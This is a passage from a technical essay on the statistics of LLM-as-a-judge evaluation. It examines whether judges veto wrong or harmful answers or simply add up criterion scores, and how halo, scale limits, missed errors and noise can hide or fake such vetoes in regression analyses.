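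In *Linear Models in Decision Making*, Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan (1974) explained why this happens so often. A weighted sum predicts well when a higher value on each cue goes with a higher outcome, whatever the other cues are, and measurement noise makes the exact shape of the rule matter even less. Most gates meet this condition, since polish may add nothing to a wrong answer but rarely lowers its score. So the good fits didn't show that clinicians were adding up cues. People also describe using non-linear rules. Kitch and Shah cite a qualitative study by Keswani and colleagues in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear transformations to decide who should get priority for a kidney.

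In Goldberg's study, the cues came from a test, but an LLM judge usually supplies both the criterion scores and the overall score. The regression therefore relates the judge's outputs to each other. If the judge fails to detect an error, neither the criterion scores nor the overall score will reflect it.

### Twenty-one judges and 87 criteria

JudgeProfile is the largest such study. Cao and colleagues collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public data sources and had 21 LLM judges, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, pick the better response in each pair. In separate calls, each judge compared the two responses on 87 criteria, such as factual accuracy, warmth and verbosity. The judges made every criterion comparison twice, once with the responses in each order. A criterion enters the regression as $+1$ or $-1$ if both comparisons favour the same response, and as 0 otherwise.

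A logistic regression on these 87 inputs predicts a judge's own choices on held-out pairs with an average accuracy of 82.2%, ranging from 71.8% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to 87.0% for Gemma-4-31B. These figures exclude the two smallest judges, which mostly picked whichever response was shown second on the criterion questions. For comparison, a pair of the remaining judges chooses the same winner about 77% of the time. Replacing each judge's own criterion readings with the majority reading of all the judges lowers the regression's accuracy only slightly, to 82.0%.

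Some of the missing 18% could come from gates or other interactions, and some from qualities outside the list of 87. Some is probably random, but Cao and colleagues recorded each overall choice only once and in one order, so their data don't show how often a judge would repeat its verdict. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether 82% is close to the best any formula could do. All their fits are linear in the criteria, and they list interactions and query-dependent weights as possible future work.

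The effect looks larger in the weights than in the accuracy. The table shows weights averaged over 19 judges, after scaling each judge's weights so that their mean absolute value across the 87 criteria is 1.

| Criterion | Weight, judge's own readings | Weight, majority readings |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy quality | 3.20 | 3.88 |
| Correct final answer | 4.29 | 3.26 |
| Harmfulness | −5.71 | −2.54 |
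| Instruction adherence | 2.45 | 2.35 |
| Hallucination rate | −2.24 | −1.49 |

The weight of −5.71 on harmfulness is weak evidence of a veto on harmful responses. It shrinks by more than half when the regression uses the majority's readings, and strategy quality and correctness then both have larger weights than harmfulness. The weight also depends on the roughly 13% of pairs in which a judge gives a stable reading on harmfulness, since most pairs contain nothing harmful or no clear difference in harm.

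Harmful pairs are so scarce that adding a veto to the model would barely change the accuracy figure. Suppose that a judge does apply a veto, and that the linear model gets a tenth of the harm-related pairs wrong because other qualities can offset harm in its predictions. Replacing the harm weight with a veto would then raise overall accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. An analyst could easily dismiss that gain as minor, although those are the pairs that a safety auditor cares about.

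The weight on correctness is also hard to interpret, because the penalty for an error is spread over several criteria. A response with a wrong final answer will often lose on step correctness, factual accuracy and logical validity too, and each of those has its own weight. In the fit for Gemma-4-31B that uses majority readings, the unscaled weight on correctness is 0.33, so moving from a tie on correctness to a win multiplies the odds by only 1.4. The larger weight on instruction adherence, 0.52, therefore doesn't show that an answer can make up for being wrong by following the instructions better.

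The most direct test for a gate isn't possible with these data, because they record only the difference between two responses, not whether each one passes or fails. A 0 for harmfulness could mean that neither response is harmful, that both are equally harmful, or that the judge's verdict changed when the order of the responses changed. The regression must give warmth the same weight in all three cases. Cao and colleagues also collected the size of each difference but didn't analyse it, and the sizes wouldn't distinguish two harmless responses from two equally harmful ones either.

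### Same readings, different winners

Cao and colleagues also examined cases in which two judges had stable readings on at least 20 of the same criteria and agreed on every one. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one criterion.

The 14.5% depends a lot on the cut-off. It is 20.8% if the judges need to share only five criteria and 7.5% if they need to share 40. A higher cut-off also selects different responses, probably ones with more obvious differences, so the drop doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from unmeasured criteria. Leaving out the two smallest judges lowers the figure to about 12%. It also varies by data source, from 8.0% on RewardBench to 27.8% on IF-RewardBench, which tests instruction following.

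The authors take this as evidence that judges have different priorities, which seems right, but judges can have different priorities without using gates. Suppose two judges agree that response A is more correct and response B is clearer. If one gives correctness twice the weight of clarity and the other does the reverse, they can pick different winners even though both use weighted sums. A veto in one judge but not the other could cause the same split, so we can't tell from the 14.5% figure whether gates are involved.

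A second result looks more like evidence of non-linear judging. For each data source, Cao and colleagues picked the six criteria with the largest weights in a fit to the source's reference labels, which record the preferred response according to people, other models or a benchmark. They turned these criteria into a written rubric and had four judges choose again. The judges now agreed with the reference labels more often, by 1.2 to 3.0 points. But a linear model based on the original criterion readings predicted their choices less well:

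| Judge | Accuracy of linear model, no rubric | Accuracy of linear model, six-criterion rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.2% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84.6% | 82.0% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 79.4% | 76.2% |

The rubric may have led the judges to treat some criteria as requirements. It could equally have changed how they read the criteria, for example by making them check instructions more carefully. Either change would lower the accuracy, because the readings in the regression were collected before the judges saw the rubric. Cao and colleagues suggest collecting the readings again under both prompts to distinguish the two explanations.

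They also compared fitting new weights to a judge's existing criterion scores with fine-tuning the judge itself, both to match the reference labels. With all the training data, fine-tuning did better by 1.4 to 3.5 points for the three Qwen judges and worse by 3.6 points for Llama-4-Scout. They suggest that interactions that a weighted sum can't capture may explain the Qwen results. But fine-tuning can also change how a judge scores each criterion, so the comparison is weak evidence for interactions of any kind.

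The new weights raised average agreement with the labels on RM-Bench from 65.1% to 94.4%. In the version of the benchmark that Cao and colleagues used, the preferred response is always plain and the rejected one elaborate and formatted. The longer response is preferred in only 3.8% of pairs, so a weighted sum can score well by penalising length, without using correctness at all. Cao and colleagues give this explanation and also report their averages without RM-Bench. The result is a real example of the problem described earlier, in which a sample contains no plain wrong answers.

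### What squares and products add

Unlike Cao and colleagues, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tried interactions in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries on which a judge compares each model's answer with a fixed baseline model's answer. Their judges rated every comparison on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, using a five-step scale from "much better" to "much worse", and then gave an overall verdict on the same scale. The prompt also instructed the judges to consider which criteria mattered most for the task and whether any fault deserved a heavier penalty.

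Feuer and colleagues fitted two models to the verdicts. The linear one has a weight for each of the five criteria. The polynomial one adds the square of each criterion and the product of each pair:

$$o = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j f_j + \sum_j \beta_{jj} f_j^2 + \sum_{j<l} \beta_{jl} f_j f_l + \varepsilon,$$

where $o$ is the overall verdict, $f_j$ the score on criterion $j$ and $\varepsilon$ the error. A square allows for a bend in the effect of one criterion. A product is an interaction term, and a negative or positive $\beta_{jl}$ means that the effect of one criterion shrinks or grows as the other rises. The authors call the higher of the two R² values the judge's schematic adherence.

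| Judge | Linear R² | Polynomial R² | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 0.035 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 0.037 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 | 0.022 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 0.025 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 | 0.032 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 0.026 |

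The 15 extra terms add between 0.022 and 0.037. That is probably more than overfitting, because each setting has 500 queries and ten or more models, and with thousands of verdicts 15 useless terms would add well under 0.01. But the extra terms explain only a small share of the variance that the linear model misses, about an eighth for GPT-4o-mini and a twenty-fifth for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning.

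A small gain in R² from including the interaction doesn't rule out a gate, because even a strict gate may add little when failures are rare. The capped grader from the previous section gives wrong answers a 2 and right answers a 6 or a 10. Suppose its scores also contain enough random noise that even the true rule has an R² of 0.74. Including the interaction then raises R² by 0.067 if half the answers are wrong, but by only 0.035 if 8% are wrong. GPT-4o-mini's gain is also 0.035, which is about what a strict gate on an occasional failure would produce, though this doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini has such a gate.

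Some other rules would produce a much larger gain. Suppose a response scores 1 if it meets five yes-or-no criteria and 0 otherwise, and that it meets each criterion independently half the time. Without noise, a linear model then has an R² of $5/31 = 0.16$. Adding the ten pairwise products raises it to $15/31 = 0.48$, and explaining the remaining variance requires products of three or more criteria. No judge in the table gains that much. If the judges had applied a veto on all five criteria to single responses, with failures that common, it would have shown up in the polynomial model's R².

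The verdicts in Arena-Hard Auto are comparisons, however, and squares and products describe comparisons poorly. If two responses trade places, a consistent judge's verdict should reverse, and so should any formula for it. Let $c$ and $s$ be the gaps in correctness and style, each running from −2 to 2. Swapping the responses turns $c$ into $-c$ and $s$ into $-s$, but leaves $c^2$, $s^2$ and $cs$ unchanged. The simplest term that reverses properly and lets a wide correctness gap weaken the effect of style is $c^2 s$, which has three factors and is not in the polynomial model.

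If the sample contained every comparison in both directions, the squares and products would add nothing for a consistent judge, however strongly its criteria interacted. On Arena-Hard Auto, the baseline stays fixed and the gaps can lie mostly on one side of zero, so the products can capture part of the effect. The size of that part depends on which models the judge compares with the baseline. The scores also have the same limitation as JudgeProfile when two answers tie on correctness.

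Feuer and colleagues put more emphasis on the unexplained variance, which averages about 55%, and interpret it as a failure to follow the rubric. This seems plausible for some judges, but the prompt tells judges to use weights that suit each task, while the regression uses one set of weights for all 500 queries. A judge that followed the prompt by giving style more weight for a poem than for a proof would therefore have a lower R².

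Missing scores add to the problem. When the software couldn't find a rating in a judge's output, it recorded "no preference". This happened for 33% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's safety ratings and for between 8% and 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's ratings, depending on the setting. The rate for QwQ-32B was never much above 5%, but its R² is also below 0.5, so parsing errors can't be the only cause. The authors also didn't measure how often each judge repeats its own verdict, so the ceiling on R² is uncertain, as it is in JudgeProfile.

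A later paper, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), uses the unexplained variance to measure bias. It takes $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ from the better of the two fits as one estimate of how far a judge's scores depend on influences outside the rubric. GPT-4o-mini gets about 0.51. A judge that followed the five-criterion veto above perfectly would get 0.72, and so would count as more biased. This is because the measure counts any rule that squares and products can't describe as bias, even when the rubric prescribes that rule.

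The unexplained variance nearly disappears at the level of whole models. Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into a rating for each model, and a linear regression then explains 99.8% of the variance in the overall ratings. Feuer and colleagues argue that this conversion hides uncertainty. It would also hide a gate, because a model's rating averages over all its right and wrong answers. The polynomial regression's R² of 1.000 may be even less informative. If the regression has one row per model, a formula with 21 coefficients can fit any dozen ratings perfectly.

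### Peer reviews and the value of one more point

Kitch and Shah give every combination of criterion scores its own predicted overall score, requiring only that the prediction never falls when a criterion score rises. They therefore don't have to choose interaction terms in advance. Reviewers for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rate a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution each from 1 to 4, so there are 64 combinations. If soundness were a hard gate, unsound papers would all have the same predicted overall score, however high their other scores.

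Some combinations are rare, and a prediction based on three or four reviews would be mostly noise. The method therefore adds a penalty for straying from the nearest weighted sum:

$$\text{average squared error} + \lambda \times \text{average squared distance from the weighted sum}.$$

A very large $\lambda$ produces a weighted sum, while $\lambda = 0$ fixes only the direction of each effect and leaves the rest to be estimated from the data. The algorithm holds back a quarter of the reviews, tries 20 values of $\lambda$ and keeps the one that predicts the held-back reviews best. So if the data show no reliable departure from a weighted sum, the method will usually return a model close to a weighted sum.

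Kitch and Shah applied the method to about 27,800 reviews each from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and human reviewers. They found that GPT-4o's way of combining the criteria was closer to the human one than Llama's was, and more consistent from review to review. They also plotted the predicted overall score against one criterion while holding the others low or high, and the curves bend differently in the two cases. These reviews therefore don't fit an additive model without a link function, in which changing the other criteria would move the whole curve up or down without changing its shape.

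A link function might still explain the curves. Ruling that out would require either a contradiction in the order of the scores, like the one in Kitch and Shah's three-by-three table, or a reversal, which their method assumes cannot happen.

An analysis of human reviews for ICLR 2026 found that one more point on a criterion went with an overall rating about 0.4 points higher for a weak paper and about 1.2 points higher for a strong one. If half the papers were weak and half strong, fitting a weighted sum would give roughly 0.8 for both, which is twice the true value for weak papers and two-thirds of the true value for strong ones.

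The pattern looks like a soft gate, but the figures pool many reviewers, who may not share a rule. On average, a weakness elsewhere removes two-thirds of the value of an improvement, reducing the credit for an extra point from 1.2 to 0.4. That average would result if every reviewer gave a weak paper 0.4, but also if two-thirds of them applied a hard gate and gave it no credit while the other third gave it the full 1.2.

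Reviewers seem to differ in how they combine criterion scores into an overall rating. Kitch and Shah compared each reviewer's rating with the rating that the pooled rule predicts from the same reviewer's criterion scores. Under a simplified model of the conference's decisions, they estimate that nearly 16% of decisions would change if every reviewer used the pooled rule. A single LLM judge with one prompt is less prone to this inconsistency than a group of reviewers, though its rule can still vary with the paper's subject.

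Kitch and Shah also suggest a way to separate error caused by the wrong form of model from error caused by a noisy judge, which the studies of Cao and Feuer both lack. They find the smallest error on the test data that could be achieved by any rule whose overall score never falls when a criterion score rises. They treat that error as noise and count only the error above it against a model. On Tripadvisor hotel ratings, where guests score six criteria such as cleanliness and location, their method cut this avoidable error by up to 69% compared with a weighted sum. Predictions of an individual guest's rating improved only modestly, because noise made up most of the total error. The noise estimate is a little too low, because the rule that defines it is fitted to the test data, but it is more informative than R² alone. A similar analysis of GPT-4o-mini could estimate how much of the unexplained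 26% was noise.

### Measuring the effect of style on failed answers

A regression can test for a gate more directly if the analyst has scores for individual responses and enough of those responses fail on correctness. The analyst estimates the effect of style on the overall score separately for responses that fail on correctness and responses that pass. Under a hard gate, style has no effect among the failing responses but does have one among the passing responses, whereas under a weighted sum the two effects are equal.

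Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 10, polish adds one point to a right answer, and scores with the same criterion values vary with a standard deviation of 1.5. With $n$ wrong answers, half of them polished, the standard error of the effect of polish is

$$\frac{2 \times 1.5}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 20 wrong answers, the standard error is 0.67, so an estimate of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about −0.8 to 1.8, which includes both a complete gate and no gate. With 144 wrong answers, the standard error is 0.25, and a complete gate and no gate are four standard errors apart. If 1% of answers are wrong, the analyst needs 14,400 answers to get 144 wrong ones, unless they oversample wrong answers. Safety violations may be rarer still in ordinary data.

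The analyst should also identify wrong answers without relying on the judge, for example by checking answers against a known solution. Otherwise, wrong answers that the judge mistook for right will be counted as right. Even with independent labels, an effect near zero shows only that polish doesn't raise the scores of wrong answers. The judge might be capping those scores, or they might already be at the bottom of the scale.

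Cao and colleagues' data would allow a related test with pairs. If a judge vetoes harmful responses, a harmless response should beat a harmful one even when it loses on warmth, detail and every other criterion. Judges gave a stable reading on harmfulness in about 13% of pairs, or roughly 6,500 pairs per judge. A separate regression on these pairs would show whether the other criteria still predict the winner. The test would also need a check of which responses are actually harmful, because a judge can find one response more harmful than another when both are acceptable.

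## How scale limits, halo and missed errors disguise a gate

When polish doesn't raise the scores of wrong answers, the judge may be applying a gate, or the scale may not go low enough to show the difference. Suppose a judge adds four points for polish whether or not the answer is right, but its prompt allows no score below 1. If a plain wrong answer would get −5 and a polished one −1, both get a 1, and the judge appears to have a gate that it doesn't have.

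A scale's ceiling can hide a real gate. If the capped grader's scale stopped at 6 instead of 10, its four scores would be 2, 2, 6 and 6. Polish would have no effect on any answer's score, so a regression would show no interaction between correctness and style.

### Floors, ceilings and compressed scales

Some judges do score near the top of the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. The two GPT-OSS judges used most of the scale, while the two Qwen judges gave mostly scores near 10. A correct answer that already scores 9.8 can gain at most 0.2 points for polish.

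Sometimes scores hit a ceiling because the sample contains mostly good answers. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found that judges bunched their scores when they graded reference translations and summaries, which are nearly all good. When they graded the outputs of real systems, every judge's average score fell and its scores spread out. An analyst who sees bunched scores can check for this by adding weaker answers.

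The obvious check for a floor is whether wrong answers get the lowest possible score. The capped grader gives them a 2 on a scale that starts at 1, so it could have scored them lower. This isn't conclusive, because judges may avoid the ends of a scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which LLM judges squeezed their scores towards the middle. If the capped grader does this too, 2 might be the lowest score it gives in practice.

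A better check is to repeat the test with milder errors, so that wrong answers score 4 or 5 and have room to move in both directions. The apparent gate should then disappear if the floor caused it and remain if it is real. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which studies how earlier scores sway a judge, used the same logic at the top of the scale. A ceiling might have explained a drop in scores between two conditions, but the average drop was still 0.23 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.34) when the analysis covered only cases away from the ceiling.

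The analyst can also ask the judge to choose between a plain and a polished wrong answer, since a comparison has no floor. If the judge picks each about equally often, the gate is probably real. If it consistently prefers the polished answer, its scores may have hit the floor of the scale, or it may have a gate but use style to break ties when the prompt forces a choice.

Judges can also compress the whole scale. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1000. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this is regression to the mean. Some essays land in the weakest fifth because a human marker was too harsh, and any second marker would tend to score those higher.

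To remove this effect, Sunkavalli used four sets of English essays, each marked by two trained human raters. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by the first rater's marks and compared the judges with the second rater. All 11 judges in this test compressed the scale on two of the sets. The third set showed no compression, and on the fourth the judges typically spread the essays further apart than the human rater did. So compression does occur, but it depends on the essays and the marking scheme, and the ENEM figures overstate it.

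Uniform compression of the scale doesn't create or remove a gate. If a judge shrinks every difference to 60% of its size, polish adds 2.4 points to a right answer instead of 4, and still adds nothing to a wrong one. The interaction is smaller and harder to detect in noisy data, but its shape is the same. The shape changes only if the judge compresses one end of the scale more than the other. Compressing the bottom weakens the effect of polish on wrong answers and can imitate a gate, while compressing the top can hide one.

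Sunkavalli's calibration results don't settle which of these happens. After calibration on 100 human-marked essays, the typical error on other essays was 160 points with a constant correction and 154 with a straight-line one, a difference too small to tell the two apart. A flexible curve could have corrected uneven squeezing, but it overfitted, and its typical error was 178 points.

The numbers on a scale also affect judges' scores, apart from the descriptions attached to them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, gave seven judges the same rubrics with the numbering reversed, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, then converted the scores back to the usual direction. In 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, scores from the normal and reversed rubrics agreed less than scores from two runs of the normal rubric. Gemma-4-31B, for example,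 repeated 98% of its scores for summaries when the rubric stayed the same, but only 81% when the numbers were reversed.

Reversing the scale's numbers gives another check for a false gate. If wrong answers pile up at 2 because the judge tends not to output a 1, the reversal should change the pattern. If the judge has a gate, it should still match plain and polished wrong answers to the same description on the scale. Kim and colleagues recommend averaging the scores from both directions, which makes sense when the goal is to rank systems, but an analyst looking for a gate should compare the directions first. If polish adds nothing to wrong answers in one direction and two points in the other, the average gain is one point, which looks like a soft gate even though neither set of scores shows one.

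If an analyst has only four average scores, one for each combination of correctness and polish, a change of scale can explain away a soft gate, as it did for the scores of 2, 2.1, 6 and 10 earlier. *Buy three but get only two* argues that the smallest effect in a two-by-two design can always be explained away like this. The interaction is the smallest effect in a soft gate, as long as correctness also raises the scores of plain answers. Better evidence for a soft gate therefore requires checks like the ones above or more levels of each criterion.

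### Halo inside the style score

Halo can hide a gate by moving it into the criterion scores. Suppose the capped grader also scores style, and gives a polished but wrong answer a 0 for style because the error lowers its scores on every criterion.

| | Correctness score | Style score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, plain | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong, polished | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Right, plain | 1 | 0 | 6 |
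| Right, polished | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The judge never gives a wrong answer credit for style, but the regression can't show this because the judge has already withheld that credit when scoring style. The weighted sum $2 + 4 \times \text{correct} + 4 \times \text{style}$ fits all four rows perfectly, so a researcher would conclude that correctness and style count equally and that one can make up for the other.

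Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria on Arena-Hard Auto, averaged over four judges. Each judge gave all five criterion scores and the overall verdict in a single pass, so the correlations could well reflect halo, even though judges were instructed not to mix criteria.

The correlations could also have other causes. The models in this comparison ranged from OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and a model that gets facts wrong often writes badly too. The prompt's definitions also overlap. An answer must follow the user's style and formatting instructions to count as correct, and according to the prompt, short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. A judge that followed these definitions exactly would give correlated scores without any halo.

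Sunkavalli separates halo from real differences in quality by measuring the correlation that remains after a statistical model accounts for essay quality, judge severity and criterion difficulty. On ENEM, the raw correlations between a judge's criterion scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, and the remaining correlations from 0.15 to 0.49. When judges and human raters scored the same English essays on the same traits, the median judge had less halo than either human rater in both sets tested. Sunkavalli still treats the comparison with humans as unresolved, because the figures change a lot depending on how the model is calibrated.

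*Autorubric*'s remedy of scoring each criterion in a separate call reduces halo. When Sunkavalli tried this with six cheaper judges on 125 essays, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six judges. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that judges give similar scores across criteria even when an answer is objectively weaker on some, and it also recommends scoring criteria independently, although this requires extra calls.

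Feuer and colleagues also compared joint and separate scoring. The scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same. That is reassuring for a leaderboard, but model averages can hide halo just as they hide a gate. Overall accuracy isn't a good check for halo either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested LLM judges with joint and separate scoring on seven benchmarks, and its main conclusions about accuracy held for both.

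Scoring each criterion in a separate call doesn't guarantee distinct scores, since a judge asked only about style can still see that the answer is wrong. In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) had judges compare responses to questions about images, one criterion at a time. The best models matched the human preference on every criterion for only 33% of open-ended questions and 53% of reasoning questions. Xiong and colleagues also propose measuring how often a judge favors different responses on different criteria, among the pairs where people do. A judge whose first impression determined every criterion score would get zero.

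A more direct test is to damage an answer in one respect and see which scores change. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) alters texts in ways that should affect only certain criteria. To test for halo around correctness, an analyst could replace the right date in a history answer with a wrong one and change nothing else. If the style score falls, the drop is halo, and the analyst can use the style score from before the change in the regression. The gate in the table above would then reappear.

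The same precaution guards against seeing a gate where there is none. Suppose a judge adds points for polish even to wrong answers, but gives those answers low, haphazard style scores. These scores no longer track the polish that raises the overall score, so a regression finds no effect of style among wrong answers. Style scores from before the error would show the effect.

### Errors the judge misses

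A judge can apply a gate to every error it notices and still look compensatory on average. Suppose the capped grader notices 70% of errors and scores the other 30% of wrong answers as if they were right. The average scores of wrong answers are then

$$\text{plain: } 0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 6 = 3.2, \qquad \text{polished: } 0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 10 = 4.4.$$

Polish adds four points to a wrong answer when the judge misses the error and nothing when the judge notices it. Because the judge misses 30% of errors, polish appears to add 1.2 points on average. The apparent effect is larger if polish also makes errors harder to notice. If the judge noticed 80% of errors in plain answers and 60% in polished ones, the average scores would be 2.8 and 5.2, and the apparent effect would double to 2.4 points.

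The full distribution of scores reveals what the averages hide:

| | Average | Gate with 30% of errors missed | Soft gate with the same average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, plain | 3.2 | 70% score 2, 30% score 6 | Most score about 3 |
| Wrong, polished | 4.4 | 70% score 2, 30% score 10 | Most score 4 or 5 |

Under the missed-error explanation, the scores form two peaks, and no polished wrong answer gets a score near the average of 4.4. Polish moves the upper peak from 6 to 10 but doesn't move the lower one.

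*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measures such peaks by taking the smallest amount of probability that must be added to leave a single peak and dividing it by the new total. For the polished wrong answers, each of the seven empty scores between 2 and 10 must be raised to 0.3, which adds 2.1 and gives $2.1/3.1 = 0.68$. The plain wrong answers get 0.47, and any distribution with a single peak gets 0. Finer scales tend to produce more peaks. On a scale with 99 levels, the paper attributes them largely to token bias, the model's tendency to output certain numbers, so a scale of 5 or 10 levels is safer for this check.

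Two peaks can also arise without a gate. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), human markers gave 334 answers almost no credit and 521 nearly full marks, with few in between, because a command usually either works or doesn't. The analyst therefore has to identify the wrong answers from a key and look for two peaks among those alone. Some judges also use very little of their scale. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar-exam essays on something close to a pass-or-fail scale. Such a judge could produce two peaks under almost any rule, so the analyst should also check that right answers of varying style get intermediate scores.

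Averaging repeated scores can destroy the evidence of a gate. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* averages 64 calls per solution in one of its checks, which is sensible for ranking. But if the capped grader detected each error on a random 70% of calls, averaging 64 calls would nearly always put a polished wrong answer within a point of 4.4, merging the two peaks into one. Keeping the individual scores also shows whether the judge misses an error every time or only on some runs, and both may occur. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two GPT judges changed about 14% of their pairwise verdicts when asked again, but many questions had no changes while others came close to an even split.

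Judges miss errors often enough for this to matter. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a majority vote of judges caught 87% of the faults that researchers had inserted into the work of clinical AI agents. At that detection rate, polish would appear to add half a point to the capped grader's score for a wrong answer. Subtler changes are harder to catch. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges with small edits. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts when an edit preserved the meaning, but only 0.319 for changing them when it altered the meaning. If the capped grader noticed only 32% of errors, polish would appear to add 2.7 of its usual four points to a wrong answer, and the gate would barely show in the averages.

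A high overall detection rate can also hide a kind of error that the grader always misses. The clinical benchmark's original grader, which checks the result of each run, caught 91% of inserted faults but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten claims. The model accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 mistakes. Zhu recommends reporting both error rates for each item, which would also show an auditor on which items a gate lets errors through.

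Checking a judge against a second judge is a poor substitute for using an answer key, because the second judge will often miss the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch examined LLM judges' verdicts on the most confident mistakes of Jev, a fast classifier that grades against rubrics. The LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

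The judge's own correctness scores are still useful for describing its rule. A regression on them treats missed errors as right answers, so it correctly shows that the judge applies a perfect gate. But someone who relies on the judge's scores needs to know that three in ten polished wrong answers get full marks, as the answer key shows.

### Noisy scores and rare failures

Random noise in the criterion scores makes a gate look weaker. *When AI Generates Covariates* (2026) derives the size of the effect for an experiment with one randomised factor, such as polish, and one noisy measurement, such as a correctness score. If $U$ is true correctness, measured from its average, and $e$ is independent noise in the score, the regression estimates

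$$\theta_{\text{obs}} = \theta\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(U)}{\operatorname{Var}(U) + \operatorname{Var}(e)},$$

where $\theta$ is the true interaction.

The same noise shrinks the estimated interaction more when failures are rare. Suppose true correctness is 0 or 1 and the judge's score adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so $\operatorname{Var}(e) = 0.01$. If half the answers are wrong, $\operatorname{Var}(U) = 0.25$ and a true interaction of 4 points is estimated at 3.8. If 1% are wrong, $\operatorname{Var}(U) = 0.0099$ and the estimate falls to 2.0, so a hard gate appears to give wrong answers half the credit for polish that correct answers get. In this example, rounding each correctness score to 0 or 1 removes nearly all the noise.

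Noise in the style scores weakens the interaction further, so the summary looks more additive than the judge is. If the two criteria are independent and noise makes up a fifth of the variance in each score, the interaction shrinks to $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of its true size, but the average effect of style only to 80%.

The formula doesn't cover noise that depends on polish or on true correctness. Mistakes in yes-or-no labels always depend on true correctness, since a 1 can only turn into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Suppose 1% of answers are wrong, and a separate grader labels 70% of them as wrong but also labels 1% of right answers as wrong. Of every 10,000 answers, it labels 169 as wrong, and 99 of those are right. Even if the main judge detects every error and applies a hard gate, so that polish adds 4 points to right answers and none to wrong ones, polish will seem to add $99/169 \times 4 =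 2.3$ points to wrong answers. An analyst can avoid this by checking every answer labelled wrong against a key, which is quick when there are only 169.

If no key exists, the analyst can have the judge score each criterion several times and average the results. If the interaction grows as more repeats are averaged, noise was hiding part of it. Averaging only reduces random noise. As Sunkavalli notes, repeated calls make a judge's scores more stable but not more accurate.

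Rare failures limit precision even with perfect labels. With $n_w$ wrong and $n_r$ right answers, half of each polished, and a standard deviation of $s$ around the fitted values, the standard error of the interaction is

$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{4}{n_w} + \frac{4}{n_r}}.$$

With $s = 2$ and 1% wrong answers, the standard error of the interaction is about 1.3 points for 1,000 responses and 0.4 for 10,000. With 1,000 responses, a hard gate with an interaction of 4 points would usually be statistically significant. A soft gate that halves the credit for polish has an interaction of 2 points and would be significant only about a third of the time. Oversampling wrong answers until they made up half of the 1,000 responses would cut the standard error to 0.25.

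Halo and missed errors make a gate harder to detect. If halo leaves only one of the ten wrong answers in the smaller sample with a high style score, the standard error of the interaction rises to 2.1 points. If the judge misses 30% of errors, the wrong answers' scores form two peaks, which widens their spread and raises the standard error to 2.2. The interaction also shrinks from 4 points to 2.8, so an analyst with 1,000 responses would probably miss a gate that the judge applies to every error it detects.

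Even these figures assume that the wrong answers are independent. Zhu found that a judge's mistakes cluster by question, and therefore calculated uncertainty by resampling whole questions instead of single answers. Ten wrong answers to the same two questions may provide little more information than two wrong answers would.

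## Experiments that vary correctness and style separately

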